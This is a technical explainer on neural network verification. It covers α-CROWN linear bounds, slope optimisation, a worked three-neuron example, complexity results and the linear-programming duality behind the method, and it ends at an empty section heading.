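# Alpha-CROWN and linear relaxation in neural network verification: bounds, branching and the evidence on scaling

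## What a neural network verifier has to prove

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given region. α-CROWN, a standard method, computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's output by replacing each nonlinear neuron with straight lines and then tuning their slopes. The program α,β-CROWN is a full verifier built around this method. Whether such methods scale to the networks engineers want to deploy depends first on what a verifier has to prove and why that is hard.

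In an ordinary neural network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes a linear formula. Linear formulas are easy to handle, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

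### A property and its margin

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot steered by a policy, a network that maps the robot's observations (here lidar distances and the position of its goal) to an action. The network outputs three scores, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. It must not choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. If sensor noise can shift each reading by up to ε, the possible inputs form a box in which each reading ranges over an interval of width 2ε around its nominal value. The verifier has to prove that left or right scores higher than forward at every point in this box.

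The margin m(x) = max(y₁, y₂) − y₀ is positive exactly when some turn outscores going forward. Because max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a), the margin is the output of a slightly larger ReLU network, so the verifier only has to show that one network output stays above zero for every input in a box. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that most properties in the literature reduce to this form. α,β-CROWN also accepts properties in this form. The property covers a single decision and leaves open the harder question of where the robot ends up after turning.

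### Why testing does not settle it

Before anyone verified the neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, certification work had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, object that no such number can rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs. The objection is easy to make concrete. The expression

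(ReLU(x − a + δ) − 2 ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ)) / δ

is zero everywhere except within δ of the point a, where it rises to 1. Three neurons can therefore hide a failure in a gap as narrow as one likes, between any two test points.

Samples could prove a property if we also knew a limit on how fast the output can change between them. The tightest such limit is the network's Lipschitz constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing this constant is intractable in general for a wide family of distance measures. Even with a known limit, the number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

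Searching for failures is still worthwhile, because a single input with a margin of zero or less refutes the property, and anyone can confirm this by evaluating the network on that input. A proof has no check this easy. It has to cover infinitely many inputs, so trusting it means trusting the method that produced it. A verifier is called sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes the property in every case.

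*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an entrant, SobolBox, that gives up soundness. SobolBox samples the input box, optimises from the most promising samples, and may report that a property holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". An interval bound may be far too loose to prove anything, but any property it does prove holds.

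In practice a verifier returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. Katz and colleagues met the equivalent of all three on ACAS Xu. Their solver proved, on all 42 networks they tried, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. It found an input on which one network broke a rule about what may follow a "weak left" advisory. It ran out of time on a rule forbidding strong turns at large vertical separation. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Soundness is also limited in practice. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding error, but they say that this does not guarantee soundness. The word "sound" usually describes the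 algorithm in exact arithmetic, and the guarantee for the program that people run is a little weaker.

### Why exact verification is hard

A complete verifier has to decide whether a ReLU network can violate a property. This problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case.

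Katz and colleagues argued for the result by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with alternatives q₁, q₂, q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum over all n clauses, which reaches n only when the assignment satisfies every clause. So a verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n can also solve the 3-SAT problem.

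Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a device that forces them to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the device Katz and colleagues used does not work, because it accepts every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1, and repaired a second gap in the proof. The theorem still holds, and in a stronger form, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

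*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a shorter proof that exact verification is NP-hard. For any graph, each vertex i gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network sums |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. This sum is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so moving that input to at least one of 0 or 1 does not lower the sum. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1, where the sum counts the edges between vertices set to 0 and vertices set to 1. Finding the largest such count is Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. A verifier that proves the output stays below k has therefore proved that no cut has k or more edges.

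Real networks have less exact weights than these constructions, but Soltanalian's main theorem shows that small random changes to the weights do not remove the worst-case hardness. Even with independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ added to every weight and constant, no exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. However, the theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian says explicitly that typical trained networks may be easier. Only experiments can show whether they are easier in practice.

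### How exact solvers work

The oldest approach treats each ReLU as an either-or choice between two states. One part of the solver picks a state for every neuron, and another uses the simplex method for linear programming to check whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this fails on large networks because the solver may have to try every combination of states. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, delays the choice. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output values to violate the ReLU function, adjusts them to repair the violation, and splits into two cases only after five repairs of the same neuron. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in a test on ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, while none of four general-purpose logical solvers solved more than two within four hours.

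Mixed-integer programming, the other main route, hands the same alternatives to an optimiser. Suppose a neuron's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues describe its output y with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. If l is at least zero, or u at most zero, the neuron is stable, meaning it has only one state over the whole box, and it needs no binary variable. Neurons that can take either state are unstable, and they slow the verifier down. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because most of the neurons were stable on the small boxes they used.

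The limits l and u thus determine how much work remains, even for an exact solver. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all valid images of handwritten digits instead of only the small box around the image being verified, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 650.

### A network with three neurons

A small example makes the problem with bounds visible, and it is simple enough to follow through every method in turn. Its margin is

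m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁),

with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1]. One can read it as the margin of a tiny policy with two sensor readings, rescaled so that the noise fills this square.

The property holds. For any a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is at least ReLU(a + b), so the first two neurons together contribute at least ReLU(2x₁). The third subtracts ReLU(x₁), which is never larger. The margin is therefore at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 at the origin. An exact solver would reach the same answer by checking cases. Three neurons have eight combinations of states, but two of these cannot occur in the interior of any region (for example, if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, so is x₁). The solver would check the other six by solving a linear problem for each.

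Interval arithmetic, the cheapest sound method, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so their ReLUs lie in [0, 2]. The third ReLU lies in [0, 1]. To get a lower limit on m, take the smallest value of each term that adds and the largest of the term that subtracts:

0.25 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −0.75.

The minimum is no lower than −0.75, as calculated, but a negative lower bound doesn't establish the sign of the margin. Interval arithmetic gives this inconclusive result because it treats each neuron's worst case separately, even though all three neurons take the same inputs. The third neuron outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1, and at that point the first two add up to 2, not 0. A better method has to account for some of this dependence without working through all eight cases.

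### The method and the tool

α-CROWN is such a method. Given a network and a box, it returns a number that is guaranteed not to exceed the minimum of the margin, and it improves that number by optimising slopes. If the number is positive, the property holds. If not, Xu and colleagues stress, no conclusion follows. On its own, then, α-CROWN is sound and incomplete.

α,β-CROWN is a complete verification tool with α-CROWN as one component. The second Greek letter refers to β-CROWN, the extension that Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, developed so that the bounds take account of branching, the splitting of a hard problem into easier ones. The tool won the annual competition in 2021 and again in 2026. By then, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it also contained two techniques for adding extra constraints (cutting planes), a branching scheme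 for nonlinearities other than the ReLU, and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put the tool's speed down to running tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

Most benchmark results are for the tool, which may solve a problem with little help from slope optimisation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, comes closer to using the method on its own. It looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN (the same kind of bound with slopes fixed by a rule), then tries α-CROWN, and stops if none of these settles the problem. At least one rival tool, Vibecheck, also uses slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN.

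### What it means to scale

"Scales to large networks" usually refers to the number of neurons or parameters. Networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A large network can have very few inputs. One benchmark includes networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, takes about 150,000 inputs.

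These two kinds of growth affect the worst-case cost differently. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (ℓ−1 of them hidden) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a verifier can check them all. Froese and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. With inputs and layers held fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, but the exponent grows with every input added. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers, the exponent is already 30. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs is fixed instead, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs there are.

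A larger input region can make verification much slower even when the network stays the same. Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that the ACAS Xu advisory does not change when each input moves by up to 0.01 from one test point. For a box ten times as wide in every direction, the proof took 14,560 seconds. A wider box leaves more neurons unstable and gives looser bounds, so the size of a verified network means little without the size of the box.

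Finally, there may be more instances, where an instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A policy, for example, has to be checked around many states. The 2026 competition gave a total of six hours to a benchmark of 1,080 instances on a small text classifier, which is 20 seconds per instance. It gave the same total to a benchmark of 18 instances on the largest image network, which is 20 minutes per instance.

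Researchers measure progress by the number of instances solved within the time limit, the running time and the number of subproblems, and these measures can disagree. The number of instances solved is the most common measure, but it depends on who picked the instances. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, removed the instances that a basic CROWN-style bound could easily verify from one of its benchmarks. Running time depends on the hardware. The number of subproblems does not depend on hardware in the same way, and it shows how much splitting the bounds have avoided, but a method with tighter bounds may need fewer subproblems and still take longer overall if each one takes much longer to solve.

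## How linear bounds are computed and their slopes optimised

Interval arithmetic gives a bound of only −0.75 for the three-neuron network because it reduces each neuron to a minimum and a maximum, which loses how the neuron depends on the inputs. Linear bounds keep this information by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of its input. When the verifier adds the neurons up, terms in x₁ from one neuron can then cancel terms in x₁ from another. No straight line can match a ReLU on both sides of its bend, so the verifier has to choose where to put the line. In this network, that choice can move the bound from −1.75 to −0.25.

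### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation, because a stable neuron is already linear over this range.

The upper line follows from the shape of the function. The ReLU is convex, so the straight line joining two points of its graph lies on or above the graph between them. Joining the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) gives

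ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any other line that stays above the ReLU on this range must be at least as high as this one at both endpoints, so it cannot be lower anywhere in between. The gap between the line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line has a height of −ul/(u − l). For the range [−1, 1] this gap is 0.5. Raising l to −0.5 shrinks it to about 0.33, which is one reason tight limits on a neuron's input matter so much.

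Below the ReLU there is a choice. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz,  0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

When α is between 0 and 1, the line αz never exceeds the ReLU, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. Every other line that stays below the ReLU on [l, u] lies on or below one of these, so a verifier can ignore the others without loosening its bounds. The best α depends on z. The line with α = 0 is exact for negative z but up to u too low for positive z, while the line with α = 1 is exact for positive z but up to |l| too low for negative z.

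Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* and set α by minimising the area between the line and the ReLU. This area, (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, with α = 1 if u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The rule takes little compute, but it depends only on the neuron's own range and ignores how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

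### The backward pass

Write z for the inputs of the last layer of ReLUs. The margin is a weighted sum of their outputs plus a constant:

m(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ) + d.

CROWN starts from this exact expression and works back towards the network's input. It assumes that the verifier already has a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ for every hidden neuron.

It begins by removing the ReLUs. To end up with a lower bound on the margin, the verifier may only make replacements that lower the sum or leave it unchanged. Where aⱼ is positive, a smaller neuron output means a smaller sum, so the lower line is the right one. Where aⱼ is negative, a larger output means a smaller sum, so the upper line is. For unstable neurons this gives

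aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ) ≥ aⱼαⱼzⱼ  if aⱼ ≥ 0,

aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ) ≥ aⱼuⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ)  if aⱼ < 0.

Neurons that are always active keep their coefficient, and those that are always inactive get a coefficient of zero. Wang and colleagues explain that only unstable neurons with a non-negative coefficient have a free slope in this pass. Each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the constant by |aⱼ| times the gap −uⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ), whatever the slopes are.

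The sum is now linear in z, with new coefficients a′ and a new constant d′. The verifier then substitutes z = Wh + b, where h holds the outputs of the previous layer. This step is exact, and it turns the coefficients into a′W and the constant into d′ + a′b. The result is a weighted sum of ReLUs one layer closer to the input, the same form as the starting expression, so the verifier repeats both steps. In these earlier layers, it chooses between the two lines by the sign of the neuron's accumulated coefficient, not the sign of any single weight. The accumulated coefficient combines every path from the neuron to the margin.

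Once the pass reaches the input, the result is a linear function that lies below the margin at every point of the box:

m(x) ≥ a·x + d.

Minimising a linear function over a box takes no search. Each input sits at its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and at its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every direction, the minimum is

a·x₀ + d − ε Σᵢ |aᵢ|.

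In the three-neuron network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range over [−2, 2] and x₁ ranges over [−1, 1], so all three neurons are unstable. The first two have coefficient 1 and take lower lines. The third has coefficient −1 and takes its upper line, (x₁ + 1)/2. Therefore

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + 1)/2
 = −0.25 + (α₁ + α₂ − 0.5)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂,

and the minimum over the square is

B(α₁, α₂) = −0.25 − |α₁ + α₂ − 0.5| − |α₁ − α₂|.

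The area rule can't decide between slopes 0 and 1 here, because both ranges are symmetric and the two slopes leave the same area. Zhang and colleagues resolve ties in favour of 1, and with slopes (1, 1) the bound is −1.75, which is one unit worse than interval arithmetic. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), who introduced the library auto_LiRPA in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, resolve ties in favour of 0, and with slopes (0, 0) the bound is −0.75. They also note that a lower slope of 0 makes the relaxation at least as tight as interval arithmetic. Other slopes have no such guarantee, and this example shows that a choice that minimises the area at each neuron can still give a looser bound than interval arithmetic.

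### Where the method came from

Several groups developed this kind of bound at about the same time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin, which also computes linear bounds layer by layer. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products of an ordinary forward pass. Fast-Lin's upper and lower lines are parallel, so the lower slope is always u/(u − l). In the example, this gives slopes of (1/2, 1/2) and a bound of −0.75.

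CROWN generalises Fast-Lin by letting the lower slope differ from the upper one. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on image classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer by comparing the certified radius, the largest change to an image for which a method can still prove that the classification stays the same. Choosing each slope by the area rule increased the average radius by 19 to 26 per cent over Fast-Lin, although the rule can fail on a particular network.

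Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019. It comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as attaching two numerical and two linear bounds to each neuron. To compute a numerical lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each earlier neuron with its linear lower bound where the weight is positive and its linear upper bound where the weight is negative, and repeats this until only inputs remain. CROWN uses the same substitution, and papers now use the two names interchangeably.

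### Limits for the hidden neurons

The backward pass needs l and u for the hidden neurons before it can start. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is a linear function of x, so the box formula gives its exact range. For neurons in later layers, the simplest and tightest option, according to Li and colleagues, is to run the same backward pass with the hidden neuron's input in place of the margin. This pass needs l and u only for earlier layers, so the verifier can bound one layer at a time, from the front of the network to the back.

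In a network with L layers of n neurons each, the verifier bounds all the neurons of layer k together by carrying an n × n table of coefficients back through k layers. Each layer requires a matrix multiplication of order n³. Over all layers, this adds up to on the order of L²n³ operations, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. The work is therefore polynomial in depth and width, but doubling the depth multiplies it by about four and doubling the width by about eight.

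Almost all of this work is bounding the hidden neurons. A single margin needs only one row of coefficients, so once the verifier has bounds on the hidden neurons, the final pass takes about as much computation as one round of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Bounding N neurons takes about as much computation as N such rounds, which Xu, Shi and colleagues judge too much for large networks. Their faster variant bounds the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and uses the backward pass only for the output. A third variant carries linear functions of the input forwards through the network. The computation it requires grows with the number of uncertain inputs, so it suits networks with few inputs and many outputs.

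Limits that take less computation are also looser. They leave more neurons unstable and raise the upper line over each of them, and the final backward pass cannot undo this. Implementations therefore mix the methods. Luna, a C++ program that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, first runs interval arithmetic over the whole network. It keeps the interval limits for neurons this shows to be stable, since they need no relaxation, and runs backward passes only for the rest.

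### Tuning the slopes

CROWN fixes every slope before it knows what the final bound will be. α-CROWN, the method Xu and colleagues proposed in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them to raise that bound. If L(x, α) is the linear function that the backward pass produces with slopes α, the aim is to find

max over α of min over x of L(x, α),

with x in the box and every slope in [0, 1]. LeCates and Wu write the objective this way. The formula in Xu and colleagues' paper has a minimum in place of the outer maximum, evidently a slip, because minimising over α would select the loosest bound.

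The method runs as follows.

1. Compute limits for all hidden neurons and identify the unstable ones.
2. Run CROWN once and take its slopes as the starting point.
3. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and minimise the resulting linear function over the box. If the minimum is positive, stop, because the property holds.
4. Compute the gradient of this minimum with respect to every slope, and move each slope a short distance in the direction that raises the minimum.
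5. Set any slope that has fallen below 0 back to 0, and any slope that has risen above 1 back to 1. Return to step 3.

Steps 4 and 5 together are projected gradient ascent. The backward pass consists of matrix products and a few simple formulas, so the software that computes gradients for training can differentiate it too. With no gradient steps, the method is CROWN.

Xu and colleagues took 100 optimisation steps for the first bound on a problem and 10 for each later subproblem, stopping early if the bound became positive or no longer improved. By default, according to *Bound Options*, auto_LiRPA uses Adam, an optimiser common in deep learning, with a learning rate of 0.5 that shrinks by 2 per cent at each step. That rate is large for slopes confined to an interval of length 1, since a slope can cross half its range in the first step.

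In the example, suppose the slopes start at (1, 1). The linear bound is then −0.25 + 1.5x₁, which is lowest at x₁ = −1. It doesn't depend on x₂, so we can set x₂ to 0. At this point the first two neurons each have an input of −1, and their lower lines contribute −α₁ and −α₂. Lowering either slope therefore raises the bound by the amount the slope falls. Gradient steps of size 0.25 take the slopes from (1, 1) to (3/4, 3/4), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), and the bound rises from −1.75 to −1.25, −0.75 and −0.25.

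| Slopes (α₁, α₂) | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.25 + 1.5x₁ | −1.75 |
| (0, 0) | −0.25 − 0.5x₁ | −0.75 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | −0.25 + 0.5x₁ | −0.75 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At slopes (1/4, 1/4), the terms in x₁ cancel because the two neurons' lower lines together offset the slope of the third neuron's upper line, even though neither lower line is the best fit for its own neuron. Both absolute values in the formula for B are zero, so no other slopes give a better bound. The bound is still below the true minimum of 0.25 because the method relaxes each ReLU separately.

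The step size matters even here. With a constant step of 0.5, the slopes go from (1, 1) to (1/2, 1/2), then alternate between (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and the bound never gets above −0.75. A shrinking step size breaks this cycle.

In a network with one hidden layer, any local maximum that the ascent reaches is also the global one. This is because the expression is linear in the slopes for each fixed x, and the minimum of a family of linear functions is concave. Deeper networks lose this property because slopes from different layers multiply one another. LeCates and Wu describe the general problem as nonconvex, and the ascent may not find the best slopes.

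Depth also helps, because the limits of a hidden neuron come from backward passes with their own slopes, which the verifier can tune too. Tighter limits lower the upper lines in the final pass, which that pass cannot adjust directly, and may make some neurons stable. Xu and colleagues compare this with linear programming, which finds the best bound for a given set of hidden limits but does not improve them. In an example they plot, the linear program's bound was much tighter than CROWN's with default slopes, but α-CROWN's soon became tighter still as the ascent improved the hidden limits too. A new linear program solved with the improved limits gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's, so most of the gain came from the limits.

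### Why every step gives a valid bound

α-CROWN nests one optimisation inside another, and only the inner one has to be exact. If the verifier missed the worst x in the box, the number it reported could be too high, and it might declare a false property proved. The closed-form minimum rules this out. The outer optimisation over slopes can go as badly as it likes, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a line below the ReLU and so every combination of slopes gives a true lower bound. An optimiser that stops early, gets stuck or computes its gradients wrongly may fail to prove a true property, but it cannot prove a false one. The step that does need care is resetting slopes to the interval from 0 to 1. A line with slope 1.2, for instance, lies above the ReLU for every positive input.

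This division of labour makes the result easy to check, because the checker does not need to examine how the optimiser found the slopes. TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration*, a module for the proof assistant Lean, stores the slopes and the linear bounds they produce. A separate program tunes the slopes before Lean replays the certificate. Rounding error remains a concern for Luna and other current tools, which compute in floating point, as LeCates and Wu acknowledge.

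The same reasoning lets a verifier combine results from different steps, because the larger of two valid lower limits for a hidden neuron is also valid. The optimisation objective contains only the output bound, so a gradient step may loosen a hidden limit, and the looser limit may make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore keeps the tightest limit it has found for each neuron and uses it in the next pass. An ordinary gradient would then be zero for the slopes used to compute any limit that had loosened, and those slopes would stop changing. Luna instead computes the gradient as if it had kept the new limit, which lets the slopes recover.

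### Separate slopes and their memory cost

Each backward pass is a separate argument, so the same neuron can have a different lower line in each one. This freedom is valuable. Suppose the example network had a second output that subtracted the third neuron twice:

0.25 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁).

The best slopes for this output are (1/2, 1/2), which give a bound of −0.75. The slopes that suit the original margin, (1/4, 1/4), lower this bound to −1.25. Using (1/2, 1/2) for the original margin lowers its bound from −0.25 to −0.75. If both outputs had to share slopes, at least one bound would be looser than it could be with its own slopes.

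Upper and lower bounds on the same quantity can also need different slopes. For an upper bound on the original margin, the choice of lines reverses, so the first two neurons take their upper lines and the third takes a lower line, whose free slope the lower bound did not use. Setting that slope to 1 gives an upper bound of 2.25, while 0 gives 3.25. In a deeper network, a single neuron may need one slope for the lower bound and another for the upper. LeCates and Wu report that sharing one set of slopes between the two often makes the bounds less precise, so Luna optimises them in separate passes, which takes more computation.

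Optimising a separate set of slopes for each neuron can take a lot of memory. Suppose a network has L hidden layers, each with n unstable neurons. The final pass for one margin needs at most Ln slopes. A neuron in layer k needs a slope for every unstable neuron in the k − 1 layers before it, so giving every hidden neuron its own set takes n²L(L − 1)/2 slopes, or twice that to cover both lower and upper limits. With four layers of 1,000 unstable neurons, the final pass uses 4,000 slopes and the hidden limits use 12 million. With 10,000 per layer, the figures are 40,000 and 1.2 billion. At four bytes per slope, the slopes for the hidden limits then take up almost 5 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's own data.

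The number of slopes for the hidden limits grows with the square of the network's width, while the number for the final pass grows linearly. A verifier can save memory by letting several hidden neurons share slopes, or by tuning only the slopes of the final pass and leaving the hidden limits as CROWN computed them. Both options keep the bounds sound but make them somewhat looser. A smaller input box also saves memory, because more neurons are then stable and need no slopes.

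α-CROWN as published leaves many such choices open, but they seem to matter less for tightness than one might expect. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with 20 gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.5 for both. Measured by the average width of the output range, Luna's bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The largest difference was about 10 per cent, and on the other ten sets it was under 3 per cent.

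### Other nonlinearities and general networks

Only the two bounding lines in the backward pass are specific to ReLU, so a verifier can handle any operation for which it has valid linear bounds. PReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a learned number p instead of setting them to zero. If p is below 1, a line through the origin stays below this function as long as its slope is between p and 1. ReLU is the case p = 0. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) extended α-CROWN to PReLU in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, because replacing PReLU with ReLU in their image decoder would have lowered picture quality by about 2 decibels. The sigmoid and tanh functions curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the input range lies on one side of zero, Zhang and colleagues use the line joining the endpoints as one bound and a tangent as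 the other. If the range includes zero, they use two tangents, each passing through one endpoint, and find where they touch the curve by binary search.

Products of two uncertain quantities, which occur in attention layers and in models of physical systems, need planes instead of lines. If x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and expanding this gives

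xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓl_y.

The upper limits of x and y give a second lower bound in the same way. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, as Li and colleagues point out, so the weight can be tuned just as α is for the ReLU.

Modern networks are also rarely simple chains of layers. auto_LiRPA, which computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN, represents a model as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge carries a result to the next. The library starts with a coefficient of 1 at the output and works backward, using each node's coefficients to compute coefficients for the nodes that feed it. If a value feeds several later operations, as in a network with skip connections, it adds up the coefficients from all of them before continuing backward. Xu, Shi and colleagues prove that this gives a valid bound for any such graph if the linear bounds for each operation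 are valid. The user only has to write the model in PyTorch. The auto_LiRPA documentation lists β-CROWN, which adds multipliers to account for branching.

The final minimisation works for any region on which a linear function is easy to minimise. Xu, Shi and colleagues give an example from language processing, in which an attacker may replace up to a fixed number of words in a sentence with synonyms. A short dynamic program goes through the sentence word by word, tracking how many replacements it has used, and finds the exact minimum of the linear function.

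The same experiments show that valid bounds can be too loose to be useful. On a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.0 per cent accuracy, the tightest method tested certified 65.0 per cent of test sentences against one synonym replacement and 38.7 per cent against six. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, with 84.9 per cent accuracy, every method tested certified less than 1 per cent of sentences against a single replacement. Those bounds used fixed slopes, and both networks were trained without any attempt to keep the bounds tight.

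## What theory says about the limits of relaxation

Slope optimisation leaves the bound for the three-neuron network at −0.25, which is 0.5 below the true minimum. Linear programming theory shows that no choice of lines around the individual neurons can raise the bound to that minimum.

### Slopes as dual variables

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. To turn the example into one, replace each neuron's output ReLU(zⱼ) with a new variable yⱼ, and require only that the point (zⱼ, yⱼ) lie in the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over the neuron's range. For an unstable neuron this region is a triangle, with one side for each of the inequalities

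y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

CROWN uses one lower line per neuron in each pass, whereas the triangle keeps both lower sides. With triangles, the program minimises 0.25 + y₁ + y₂ − y₃ over all inputs in the square and all outputs in their triangles. At x = (0, 0), every neuron's input is 0, so the triangles allow y₁ = y₂ = 0 and y₃ as high as 1/2, the height of the third neuron's upper line there. These values give an objective of −0.25, so the minimum is at most −0.25.

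Duality shows that it cannot be lower either. Multiplying valid inequalities by non-negative weights and adding them gives another valid inequality. If the weights reproduce the objective on one side and leave only a constant on the other, that constant is a lower bound on the minimum. Finding the weights that give the highest constant is another linear program, called the dual. By strong duality, if the original program has a minimum, the best bound from the dual equals it.

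In the example, y₁ has coefficient 1 in the objective, so the weights on y₁ ≥ z₁ and y₁ ≥ 0 have to add up to 1. Call them α₁ and 1 − α₁. The weighted sum is

y₁ ≥ α₁z₁,

which is CROWN's lower line. The slope is therefore a dual variable: it is the share of the weight that falls on the sloping side of the triangle. The third neuron has only one upper side, which gets a weight of 1. Weights on the limits of x₁ and x₂ cancel whatever multiples of the inputs are left over, and they account for the two absolute values in the formula for B(α₁, α₂). So B is the dual objective. Since B(1/4, 1/4) = −0.25, the minimum of the linear program is −0.25, and both the slopes and the point (0, 0) are optimal.

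In a deeper network, the backward pass builds such a set of weights one layer at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that with the hidden limits held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle program. α-CROWN can at best reach this optimum, and may fall a little short after a finite number of gradient steps. The proof also covers the extra constraints that branching adds.

Because α-CROWN works on the dual problem, it has a valid bound after every gradient step. A solver that moves through feasible points such as (0, 0) only has values at or above the minimum until it finishes, and these cannot prove the property. The dual calculation also runs well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that it is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

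### The convex relaxation barrier

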